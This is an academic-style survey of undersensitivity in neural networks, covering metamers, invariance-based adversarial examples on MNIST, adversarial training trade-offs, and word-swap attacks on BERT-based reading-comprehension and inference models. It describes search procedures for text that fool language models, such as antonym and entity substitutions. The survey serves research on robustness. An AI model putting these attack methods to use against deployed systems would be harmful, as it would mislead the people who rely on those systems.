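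Under these conditions, the logits contain all the information about the label that is present in the shifted images. The proof takes two steps. The first two conditions make I(y; z_n) zero on the shifted data, so the total information I(y; x) equals I(y; z_s | z_n), which by the last condition is at most I(y; z_s). But the logits are computed from the image and can't contain more information than it does, so the two quantities are equal. (As printed, the theorem equates the information in the logits with the information in the original images. The proof establishes this for the shifted ones, which may contain less.)

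The MNIST network does not meet the first condition, because its unused values still contain much information about the digit. The last condition is harder to interpret, because it excludes cases where two pieces of data are informative only together.

### A two-bit example

Suppose an image consists of two bits. Bit a is a shortcut, such as the background colour, and bit b is the object's shape. The true label is b. In the training images a and b are always equal, so a classifier can use either one without making a mistake. Let the classifier's logits depend only on a, so it always predicts a.

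The network must be invertible, so its unused part has to contain whatever is needed to recover b. The simplest choice is b itself. Another is a XOR b, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Together, a and a XOR b determine b.

| a (prediction) | b (true label) | In the training data? | Unused part holds b | Unused part holds a XOR b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
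| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 |

If the unused part holds b, the attack succeeds. An attacker combines the logits from the image (0, 0) with the unused value from (1, 1) and runs the network backward to get the image (0, 1). Its true label is 1, but the network still predicts 0. The new loss penalises this arrangement because, on the training images, the second classifier can predict the label directly from the unused part.

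If the unused part holds a XOR b, it is 0 for every training image and gives the second classifier no information. The new loss is then as low as it can be, but the prediction still does not depend on b. The network predicts 0 for both the images (0, 0) and (0, 1), although their true labels differ, so it is just as undersensitive as before.

The theorem's last condition excludes this case. If a and b are independent in the shifted data, neither a nor a XOR b alone gives any information about b, but together they determine it. I(y; z_s) is therefore 0 while I(y; z_s | z_n) is 1 bit, which violates the condition.

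The attack would not reveal the problem either. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend running it after training to check whether the new loss has worked, but here all training images have the same unused value, so swapping that value between two of them changes nothing.

No other loss computed from these training images could solve the problem by itself. Since a and b are always equal, the data don't show which one the label depends on. A network that predicts b and stores a XOR b would get the same loss. Identifying the right bit requires another source of information, such as images in which the two bits differ, or a network design that makes shapes easier to learn than backgrounds.

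The theorem rules out a loss of information from the logits, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses that information correctly, so the prediction can be wrong even when the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose the logit for class 1 minus the logit for class 0 is −11 for the image (0, 0), −9 for (0, 1), 9 for (1, 0) and 11 for (1, 1). These logits reveal both bits, so they contain all the information about the label. But the predicted class depends only on the sign of the difference, which is determined by the first bit.

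### Removing a planted shortcut

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the new loss on data with a similar conflict. Their dataset, shiftMNIST, adds a shortcut to the digits in the training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge reveals the class, and the test images lack this pixel. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, while the test images pair digits and textures at random.

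| Shortcut and training | Error with shortcut intact | Error with shortcut removed or randomised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel, ordinary loss | 0.00% | 57.09% |
| Pixel, new loss | 0.02% | 34.73% |
| Texture, ordinary loss | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Texture, new loss | 0.53% | 59.99% |

All four rows are for the same invertible design. The new loss lowered the error by about 22 percentage points with the pixel and 14 with the texture. The paper's headline improvements of up to 38 and 28 points come from comparing the invertible network trained with the new loss to an ordinary ResNet trained with the old one. The ResNet had errors of 73.80% and 87.83%, so part of the headline gain comes from the difference in design.

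The new loss helped, but the network trained with it was still wrong more than half the time with random textures. The same kind of network had an error of about 0.4% on the normal digits.

Jacobsen and colleagues say that removing or randomising the shortcut rules out combined effects between it and the digit. This does not ensure the theorem's last condition, because that condition concerns the logits and the unused values. In the two-bit example, a and b have no combined effect on the label after the shift, but a and (a XOR b) do.

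The error rates also don't measure undersensitivity directly. Deleting the pixel from an image of a 3 leaves the true label the same, so a changed prediction shows oversensitivity. The texture test comes closer, because a network that predicts "3" for both a 3 on its usual texture and a 5 on that same texture has ignored the change of digit. But the results don't show in what share of the mistakes the prediction matched the texture.

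### Networks trained on small perturbations

Adversarial training, which researchers developed to reduce oversensitivity, also changes which images a network treats as the same. The network learns from images to which a program has added the most harmful small perturbation it can find. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues compared networks trained this way with standard ones of the same design in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019).

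They took two photographs and altered the first until its values in the network's second-to-last layer were close to those of the second. With a standard network, the altered picture often still looked like the first photograph, as in the attacks by Sabour and Jacobsen, but with an adversarially trained network it came to resemble the second. When they limited how much the picture could change, they could match the second photograph's values closely in the adversarially trained network only if the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

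These findings concern the second-to-last layer, though Tramèr and colleagues describe them as being about the logits. The difference matters because a network can have few metamers at the second-to-last layer and still have many at the logits. Two images with the same values in that layer must have the same logits, but the reverse need not hold. Many of the experiments used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird", so there were only nine logits to match.

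*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) uses a separate network to turn a classifier's logits into images, with random noise filling in whatever the logits don't determine. Changing the noise altered the meaning of the images less for an adversarially trained ResNet-152 than for a standard one. This suggests that adversarial training makes the logits determine more of an image's meaning. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that the same kind of training can make the predicted class too stable.

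### Metamers that people can't recognise

Jacobsen and colleagues relied on readers to see that their metamers showed something else. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) tested recognition with human participants in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. They also started from random noise instead of a second photograph, and adjusted the noise until one layer of a network responded to it as it did to a given photograph. They did the same with recorded speech and networks that recognise words.

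A metamer is an image generated to match the original's activations at one layer of a network. Since every later layer depends on the matched one, the network's final prediction should stay the same. If the network were insensitive only to differences that people ignore when they name an object, people should still recognise the metamer. Metamers for early layers were recognisable, but those for the deepest layers were not.

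Many of these deep metamers look like noise. They have no correct answer, like a question reduced to the word "did", so they are not strictly examples of undersensitivity. Jacobsen's ship with a cat's logits is an example because it has a new correct class. Still, a noise pattern with a cat's inner values shows that the network needs very little of what people use to recognise a cat.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that people might also have private metamers. An image made to match one person's brain activity might be unrecognisable to other people, just as the networks in the study often failed to recognise each other's metamers. Another reviewer objected that the matches were imperfect. Some metamers produced responses with a correlation of only 0.9 to the original's, so poor matching might explain part of the result.

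Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) addressed both points in a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They accepted a metamer only if it matched the original much more closely than random pairs of natural images or sounds matched each other, and if the network gave it the same class as the original. Typical correlations were close to 1, and the remaining differences in matching did not predict which metamers people recognised.

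About 20 people in each experiment sorted pictures into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, including five trained on larger datasets, people's recognition of metamers from the last stages fell to near chance. Their wrong answers for late-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern, so the pictures did not consistently look like some other object. For speech, where people chose from 793 words, recognition also fell sharply at late stages.

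The loss function that Jacobsen and colleagues blamed can't be the whole explanation. Networks trained without class labels, by learning to give similar values to different crops of the same picture, had late-stage metamers that were just as hard to recognise. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise. These results concern noise-like metamers in ordinary networks, so they don't refute the argument about cross-entropy, but they show that networks trained without that loss also ignore too much.

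Adversarial training helped most consistently, making metamers easier to recognise in every image network the study tried. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Even with adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images in every case. A network's resistance to small perturbations is a poor guide to what it ignores. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between this resistance and how recognisable their metamers were was 0.31, which was not significant. Two other modified networks resisted small perturbations equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

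The 2023 study also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Late-stage metamers of a standard network were usually recognised only by that network, and those that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. In response to the objection about private human metamers, Feather and colleagues argue that changes to training and design can reduce these peculiarities, so a system can recognise objects without having them to the same degree. They concede that nobody can yet compute a metamer for a human brain. *MAME* approaches this problem by using people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

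If the peculiarities differ between networks, matching an image to several networks at once should remove many of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tried this by switching to a different network every few steps while adjusting the image. Late-layer metamers made for groups of networks could look natural and recognisable, while those made for single networks were unrecognisable.

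Researchers have since used metamers to study other kinds of model. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that process graphs, and *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) examines models of the visual system. A model could pass the test without being a good account of human vision. Feather and colleagues note that a program that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for an image would be the image itself.

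The search method also affects which images are found. Feather and colleagues warn that adjusting noise step by step may not sample a network's metamers evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares such metamers with images from a search for large changes that a network ignores. For the late layers of standard networks, this second search produced images that differed more from the original photograph than the metamers did, but that other networks recognised far more often.

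## How training against small perturbations increases undersensitivity, from 2019

In March 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that adversarial training, which teaches networks to withstand small perturbations, increases undersensitivity to small changes in an image. They altered handwritten digits just enough that people read a different digit, and the trained networks often kept their original answer. The same five researchers gave a fuller account in 2020 (Tramèr and colleagues). Results with metamers suggest the opposite effect, since adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise.

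### Limits on the size of a change

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Researchers measure the size of a change to these values with a norm. Three are common:

- The l0 norm is the number of pixels that change.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

In adversarial training, engineers perturb the training images but keep their recorded labels. They choose a norm and a radius, ε, to limit the perturbations. They usually search for harmful perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and moves the image back within the radius whenever it leaves.

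The robust accuracy of a network f is the share of test images x, with recorded labels y, for which f(x + Δ) = y for every perturbation Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε. This measure assumes that no perturbation within that radius changes the true label. If one does, the network has to misclassify the perturbed image to count as robust on x.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such perturbations. Their definition of an invariance-based adversarial example, x*, adds a size limit, ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. Without this limit, any ordinary mistake would qualify. The network must also have classified x correctly, and people must still be able to read x* as some digit. The attack on invertible networks kept the logits the same, but this one only has to keep the predicted class the same.

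Jacobsen and colleagues describe two extreme classifiers. The first labels every image "3". It is perfectly robust because no perturbation can change its prediction, but it is also as undersensitive as a classifier can be. The second, more realistic classifier turns every pixel fully black or white, using a threshold of 0.5, before it classifies the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this step reduces accuracy only slightly and removes most perturbations smaller than 0.5. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by drawing grey strokes with a value of 0.4, the step removes those strokes too, and the classifier receives the same 1 as before.

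### Why no radius prevents both errors

Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and two altered versions. One has almost invisible noise, at an l2 distance of 24.3 from the original. In the other, the ball is gone and a strawberry is the main object, yet the distance is only 23.2. Any radius large enough to cover the noise also covers the strawberry. (They concede that the label of this picture is ambiguous, because it contains two objects.)

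Tramèr and colleagues generalize this argument. They call a distance "aligned" with the judge if every image is nearer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel norms are misaligned because moving a digit sideways by a few pixels can change more than a hundred pixels without changing which digit it is, while they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20.

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to image x that changes its true label. If the distance is misaligned at x, some image of the same class is at least ε* away from x, and usually farther. Training with a radius below ε* doesn't cover that image, so the network may misclassify it, which is oversensitivity. A radius above ε* covers the nearest image of another class, so a network that meets the training goal gives that image the same label as x, which is undersensitivity.

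The argument shows only that training with a small radius can't guarantee the right prediction on the distant image. A network trained this way could still get that image right for some other reason, and a perfect classifier makes neither mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled image of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest one. That label would always be right, because the example from the correct class is always nearer than the others. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one could construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't.

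Alignment is strict because it requires every 8, however written, to be nearer to a given 8 than any other digit is. The proof therefore does not rule out distances that are imperfect but better than a pixel norm.

### Turning one digit into another

To find small meaning-changing edits under the l0 norm, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that works as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits.
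2. Make many variants of these by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, slanting them and resizing them. These changes should leave each digit readable.
3. Pick the variant that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
4. Sort the differing pixels into clusters and try applying each combination of clusters to the 8. A network trained to generate digits scores how plausible each result is, which lets the program drop unnecessary changes.

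The last step halved the number of changed pixels on average, and successful edits changed about 26 of the 784. For the l∞ norm, the program blended the original towards another digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Neither method uses a classifier, so every network gets the same images. People had to judge whether each edit worked. Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit.

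| Limit on the change | Program succeeded | Person succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l0 | 55% | – |
| l∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a radius of 0.4, a person could turn most digits into other digits, but the program wasn't very good at finding the edits.

The 55% is probably too high for the stated rule. Tramèr and colleagues report that people kept the original label for 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18. Adding 55 successes would bring the total to 107, while the 48 successes given in the text of the 2019 paper bring it to 100. The text also gives 14 successes for the l∞ edits, although the table has 21. The higher figures may count every image whose most common answer changed, however small the majority.

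### How often the networks followed the change

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the successful program-made edits and counted how often each agreed with people about the new digit. Binary-ABS, one of the three networks in the table, combines black-and-white thresholding with a separate model of what each digit looks like. All three got 99% of unmodified digits right.

| Edited digits | Undefended network | PGD-trained, radius 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
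| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| l∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| l∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% in earlier tests with ordinary adversarial perturbations of up to 0.4, but it was right 8% of the time on edits of the same size that changed the digit. The undefended network did worse at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller edit is less likely to change a network's prediction, even when it changes the digit a person sees.

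The percentages at 0.4 come from only about 37 successful edits, so 51%, 16% and 8% correspond to roughly 19, 6 and 3 images. The PGD-trained network had learned to resist changes only up to 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating its result at 0.4 as a successful attack on that defence. When a network disagrees with people, that doesn't prove undersensitivity, since the network may have switched to a third digit.

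The evidence in 2019 was even weaker. In the workshop paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the l0 edits, slightly less than the PGD-trained network's 56%, and on none of the l∞ edits. The large gap between defended and undefended networks appeared only in 2020, with a different undefended network, a ResNet-18.

Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the case by using PGD to train a series of otherwise similar networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less as the radius grew, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 were more undersensitive than undefended ones. The training also increased undersensitivity to edits of sizes at which it gave little protection against ordinary attacks. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks of size 0.3, but was already more undersensitive than an undefended network to edits of 0.3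 and 0.4.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in another network, using 100 of the hand-made digits. PGD training at 0.3 raised the network's accuracy against ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9%, but its accuracy on the hand-made digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

### A proof that guarantees wrong answers

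The most striking result concerns a network with certified robustness. Another team had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, this network gives the recorded label under every perturbation of up to 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the network on all 100 program-made edits of size 0.4, including the unsuccessful ones. It gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made edits, its label matched people's 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

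The network's agreement with people fell from 63% on the program-made images to 12% on the hand-made ones because the hand-made edits changed the digit people saw more often, in about 88% of images compared with 37%. The network behaved in much the same way on both sets. Its agreement rates are about what a network that never changed its answer would get.

The proof correctly establishes that f(x + Δ) = y throughout the radius, where y is the old label. It doesn't establish that these predictions are correct, because the true label can change within the radius, and wherever it does, the proof guarantees that the network is wrong. If the 50 hand-edited digits are typical, at least 75% of test images (87% + 88% − 100%) are both covered by the proof and open to an edit that changes the digit, so the network is guaranteed to be undersensitive on them.

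### Features that survive too much

Such a network still classifies ordinary digits well, so it must rely on something that predicts the digit and that a perturbation of 0.4 can't disturb. Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of shortcut an "overly robust" feature. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count is a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8, but it is fairly predictive in MNIST because the makers of the dataset centred and standardised the images.

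They illustrate the idea with a small artificial task. Each input has a true label of +1 or −1 and two main features:

- The feature x₁ is half the true label, so it is +0.5 or −0.5. Its sign determines the true label.
- The feature x₂ is +1 or −1. In the world at large it matches the true label only slightly more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. In the tidied dataset it matches far more often, say 95.5%.

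A classifier that predicts the sign of x₂ is right on 95.5% of the dataset. No perturbation smaller than 1 can flip that sign, so its robust accuracy is also 95.5% at a radius of 0.99. But an attacker can take an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 and subtract 0.6 from x₁. The true label becomes −1, while the classifier still predicts +1. Within this radius, an attacker can change the true label of every input the classifier gets right without changing its prediction.

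The classifier that uses x₁ is the better one, yet its robust accuracy at 0.99 is zero, because an attacker can always flip the sign of x₁. Robust training at this radius would therefore favour the shortcut. (Tramèr and colleagues also use the task to explain oversensitivity, by adding many weakly predictive features. That part of the argument doesn't work as printed, because x₁ already contains everything the input reveals about the label, so the most accurate classifier has no reason to use the others.)

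The example suggests a remedy. If people know that x₂ shouldn't matter, they can vary it at random in the training data, so that only x₁ remains useful. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits. High robust accuracy at large radii also became harder to reach, which is expected if some perturbations that large change the digit. But networks trained this way at large radii were still more undersensitive than an undefended network.

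Rauter and colleagues tried training on both kinds of altered image at once, by having ten people label 500 program-made edits and mixing these into PGD training. The network reached 79% accuracy against ordinary attacks and 71% on the hand-made digits, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% after PGD training alone. The undefended network still did better on the hand-made digits, at 80%. Training on the two kinds one after the other worked less well, because the network lost much of its resistance to ordinary attacks.

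The labels also had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues used the program's labels instead, the accuracy of a previously undefended network on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text. They tested for oversensitivity by replacing words with synonyms, and for undersensitivity by replacing one word with its antonym, as Niu and Bansal had done with dialogue. They used two tasks that take pairs of sentences as input, natural language inference on MNLI and deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", BERT still classified the question as a duplicate of the one it had been paired with.

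Replacing a word with its antonym can't be expected to change every label, so Chen and colleagues left out "neutral" inference pairs and question pairs that were not duplicates. They then trained BERT with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with near-synonyms during training and can certify the result. On MNLI, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, while the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

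One possible reason is that the method chooses synonyms by finding words with similar vectors. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors too, because they occur in similar sentences. Some of the "synonyms" may therefore have changed the meaning, in which case the training would have taught the model to ignore changes that should affect its prediction, just as too large a radius would.

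To counter the trade-off, Chen and colleagues proposed Balanced Adversarial Training. It uses the model's internal representation of each input, a list of numbers computed just before the prediction. Training pulls the representation of the synonym version, x_s, towards that of the original, x, and pushes the antonym version, x_a, away. With d as the distance between two representations, one variant adds this "pairwise" penalty to the usual loss:

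α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a)).

The other variant, the "triplet" penalty, compares the two distances directly:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

Suppose the synonym version is at a distance of 0.10 and the antonym version at 0.15. With m = 1, α = 1 and β = 1.2, the pairwise penalty is 0.10 + 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.12, and the triplet penalty is 0.95. If training moves the antonym version to 0.90, the penalties fall to 0.22 and 0.20. The distance runs from 0 to 1, so a margin of 1, unlike the small margin in the dialogue work, gives training a reason to move the antonym version farther away until it reaches the maximum distance.

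The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against BERT, so lower is better. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training with synonyms. (The paper's table puts ordinary training on MNLI at 57.5% for antonyms, slightly above the 56% in its text.)

| Training | MNLI, antonyms | MNLI, synonyms | Quora, antonyms | Quora, synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 36.6% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
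| A2T | 56.5% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 14.7% |
| SAFER | 63.3% | 10.6% | 50.1% | 4.8% |
| Balanced, pairwise | 35.5% | 26.7% | 22.5% | 16.0% |
| Balanced, triplet | 34.3% | 25.7% | 16.2% | 15.7% |

Balanced training reduced both kinds of failure compared with ordinary training, without lowering accuracy on MNLI, but it protected against synonym substitutions much less than SAFER did.

In the A2T row, training made BERT less oversensitive without making it more undersensitive, which complicates the claim of a general trade-off. On the Quora questions, both measures improved. With RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose by one to two points. Chen and colleagues also tested SAFER with negations instead of antonyms, and found a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MNLI. Robust training for text can increase undersensitivity, but how much depends on the method and the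 edit.

No one labelled the edited sentences, so some antonym edits may have left the correct answer unchanged. A model trained to be stable would then be right to keep its prediction, but the test would count this against it, so part of the rise under SAFER could be spurious. The gains from balanced training are also uncertain, because the antonyms in training and testing came from the same dictionary and the model may simply have learned to react to antonyms. An attack also counts as a failure whenever the prediction changes, even if the new prediction is wrong.

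### Photographs and ordinary radii

MNIST is an unusual dataset, and 0.4 is a very large radius for it. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. The standard l∞ radius for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs, is 8/255, or about 0.03. One could therefore object that Tramèr and colleagues had shown only that choosing too large a radius on an artificial task causes problems. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist sizeable perturbations, and they predicted that the problem would appear elsewhere once such networks existed.

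In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues doubled the CIFAR-10 radius to 16/255. Perturbations this large can change what a picture shows. One made a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still used the label "frog". Accuracy on unaltered photographs dropped from 81.1% to 64.9% with PGD training, and from 80.5% to 75.3% with a variant called TRADES. An excessive radius is therefore easier to notice here than on MNIST, where the defended networks still scored 99% on normal digits.

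Addepalli and colleagues' method lets the network change its prediction for strongly altered pictures. Once the perturbations are large enough, half of the training steps train the network to match a blend of its own predictions for the original picture and for an even more heavily altered one. The half-deer can then receive some probability of being a deer. The other steps use perturbations chosen to look small to people. They report better robustness than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. But the method uses the network's own predictions in place of human judgment, and the tests measured accuracy on normal pictures and resistance to attack, not whether the prediction changes when the picture's true class does.

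In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that perturbations of 8/255 can change the true label, although Addepalli and colleagues consider perturbations of that size invisible. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at this radius, a record. An attack program fooled it on the remaining 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify those altered pictures. The researchers judged 727 of them "invalid", meaning that no person recognised the original class with high confidence and fewer than two of the four judges named it at all.

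For 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. The network had responded to a real change in the picture, so it was not undersensitive, but the benchmark counted its answer as an error. To score 100%, a network would have to keep giving these pictures their old labels, which would be undersensitivity. The usual measure of robustness therefore favors some undersensitivity even at the standard radius, though only on about 3% of test pictures. That share is a rough estimate because there were only three human judges, all from the research team.

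*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases with perturbations within 8/255. In its examples, both the network and the people who looked at the altered pictures mostly mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. The note does not report how often such cases occur.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured how easily people change their answers on larger photographs. They sorted animal pictures into nine categories and used an adversarially trained network to design perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 30. Random changes of this size hardly affect people's answers, and changes designed with a standard network also had little effect. But those designed with the adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers.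 When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

A network trained to ignore every change up to 30 would therefore be badly undersensitive. The network used to design these perturbations was trained at a radius of only 3. People needed about twice as much perturbation as a similar network to change their answers equally often, so such networks are still more sensitive than people in these directions. The conflict that Tramèr and colleagues described does exist for photographs, but networks trained at small radii are generally not yet too stable to nearby changes.

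### Changes without a size limit

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) studied changes larger than those used in training. They altered one ImageNet photograph step by step to look like another, for example turning a goose into a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would most affect the network's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose.

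They conclude that adversarial training makes undersensitivity worse. Their main evidence comes from mixing the starting image with two of these final images in various proportions. The average confidence in the starting class across the mixtures was 0.56 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one. But for DeiT-S, which has a different design, the average was lower with adversarial training (0.59) than without it (0.68).

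The adversarially trained networks did better on other measurements in the same study. The final images for the standard ResNet-50 were almost identical to the target photographs, with an average l∞ distance of 0.046. For the adversarially trained version, the distance was 0.746, and traces of the starting image sometimes remained visible. Adversarial training thus made it harder to turn an image into a perfect picture of a dog while keeping the label "goose". The mixtures on which adversarially trained networks did worse are overlaid photographs, many of which have no clear true label, so confidence in them is weak evidence of undersensitivity.

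Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They adjusted random noise until the network was confident, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, this number was lower for those with higher robust accuracy, but even for the most robust networks it was still far above the number for photographs.

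Here robustness goes with a narrower set of accepted images, which seems to contradict the MNIST results, but the two tests used different kinds of images. Most of the images here are noise to a person, so they have no true label, and accepting them is overconfidence of the kind that Feng and colleagues found with fragments of questions. Tramèr and colleagues tested readable digits close to real ones. A network can reject more noise and still be too stable very close to a real image. The threshold may also exaggerate the difference, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even when they classify a test photograph correctly.

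### Measuring robustness when the label can change

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This corrects the score for only one network and one attack. The attack would produce different pictures for another network, and people would have to check those too.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes the correction in theory, for simple models where the true labelling rule is known. It defines a "consistent" robust error, which counts only perturbations that leave the true rule's score unchanged. This error is a lower limit on the real rate of oversensitivity because it omits perturbations that change the score but not the label. The usual robust error is an upper limit because it also counts perturbations that change the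 label.

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out that robust accuracy measures stability, not correctness, and that noise, blur and a change of class can all have the same l∞ norm. They replace the pixel norm with Projected Displacement, which measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards another class. If the nearest boundary in some direction is 10 units away and a perturbation moves the image 5 units that way, its threat in that direction is 0.5. The overall threat is the largest value over all directions that lead to another class. Every perturbation that changes the true label scores at least 1, so a limit below 1 excludes them all, while heavy blur or noise can still score low.

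As the proof by Tramèr and colleagues implies, this exact version requires knowing where the true classes end, as a perfect classifier would. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the directions from training images of other classes. In their ImageNet experiments, the estimate separated harmless corruptions from changes of class about as well as DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity. But it can't guarantee that every perturbation below the limit preserves the true label.

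## Altered questions and hand-edited pairs in reading comprehension, 2020

In February 2020, Welbl and colleagues released a study that tested reading comprehension models for undersensitivity using complete questions. They presented it as a continuation of earlier research, crediting Jacobsen and colleagues with demonstrating the failure in computer vision, and Niu and Bansal with investigating it in dialogue and training against it with a max-margin loss. Input reduction had left fragments with no clear right answer, so Welbl and colleagues replaced words instead of deleting them. They also set out to correct the fault. They wrote that Feng and colleagues had only highlighted it, which overlooks the entropy training in Feng and colleagues' paper.

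The main example is a passage about Fort Caroline, a French fort that the Spanish attacked and renamed San Mateo. The model was BERT Large, trained on the version of the Stanford dataset that includes unanswerable questions. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", it answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the question became unanswerable, but the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

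### How the search works

The search has two versions. One swaps named entities, such as people, places and organisations, and the other swaps ordinary words for others of the same part of speech. Both draw their replacements from the Wikipedia passages in the training data, which supplied about 5,100 entities of each type and 2,300 words for each part of speech. The search works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original question x and note its answer ŷ and the probability P(ŷ | x).
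2. Replace one entity or word with random alternatives of the same type, trying up to η of them.
3. For each altered question x′, compute the rise in probability, Δ = P(ŷ | x′) − P(ŷ | x).
4. If Δ is above zero for any of them, stop and count a successful attack. Otherwise keep the five best and make another swap in each, for up to ρ rounds.

The search runs the model at most 5 × ρ × η times per question. The largest budget in the main experiments, six rounds with 256 alternatives, allows up to 7,680 runs. The search needs only the model's output probabilities, not its internal values.

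Requiring the probability to rise is stricter than requiring the same answer, because it excludes edits that leave the answer unchanged but slightly lower its probability. The preprint describes a rise as sufficient for the prediction to stay the same, but this is guaranteed only if the new probability is above one half. Otherwise, another answer could now be more probable. In one published example, the probability rises only from 0.38 to 0.40.

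### How many attacks were valid

The error rate is the share of questions for which the search finds at least one successful attack, excluding questions the model declines to answer. BERT Large had an error rate of 54.7% with entity swaps at the largest budget. Word swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions with a single round of 32 alternatives, and on 95% with a larger budget.

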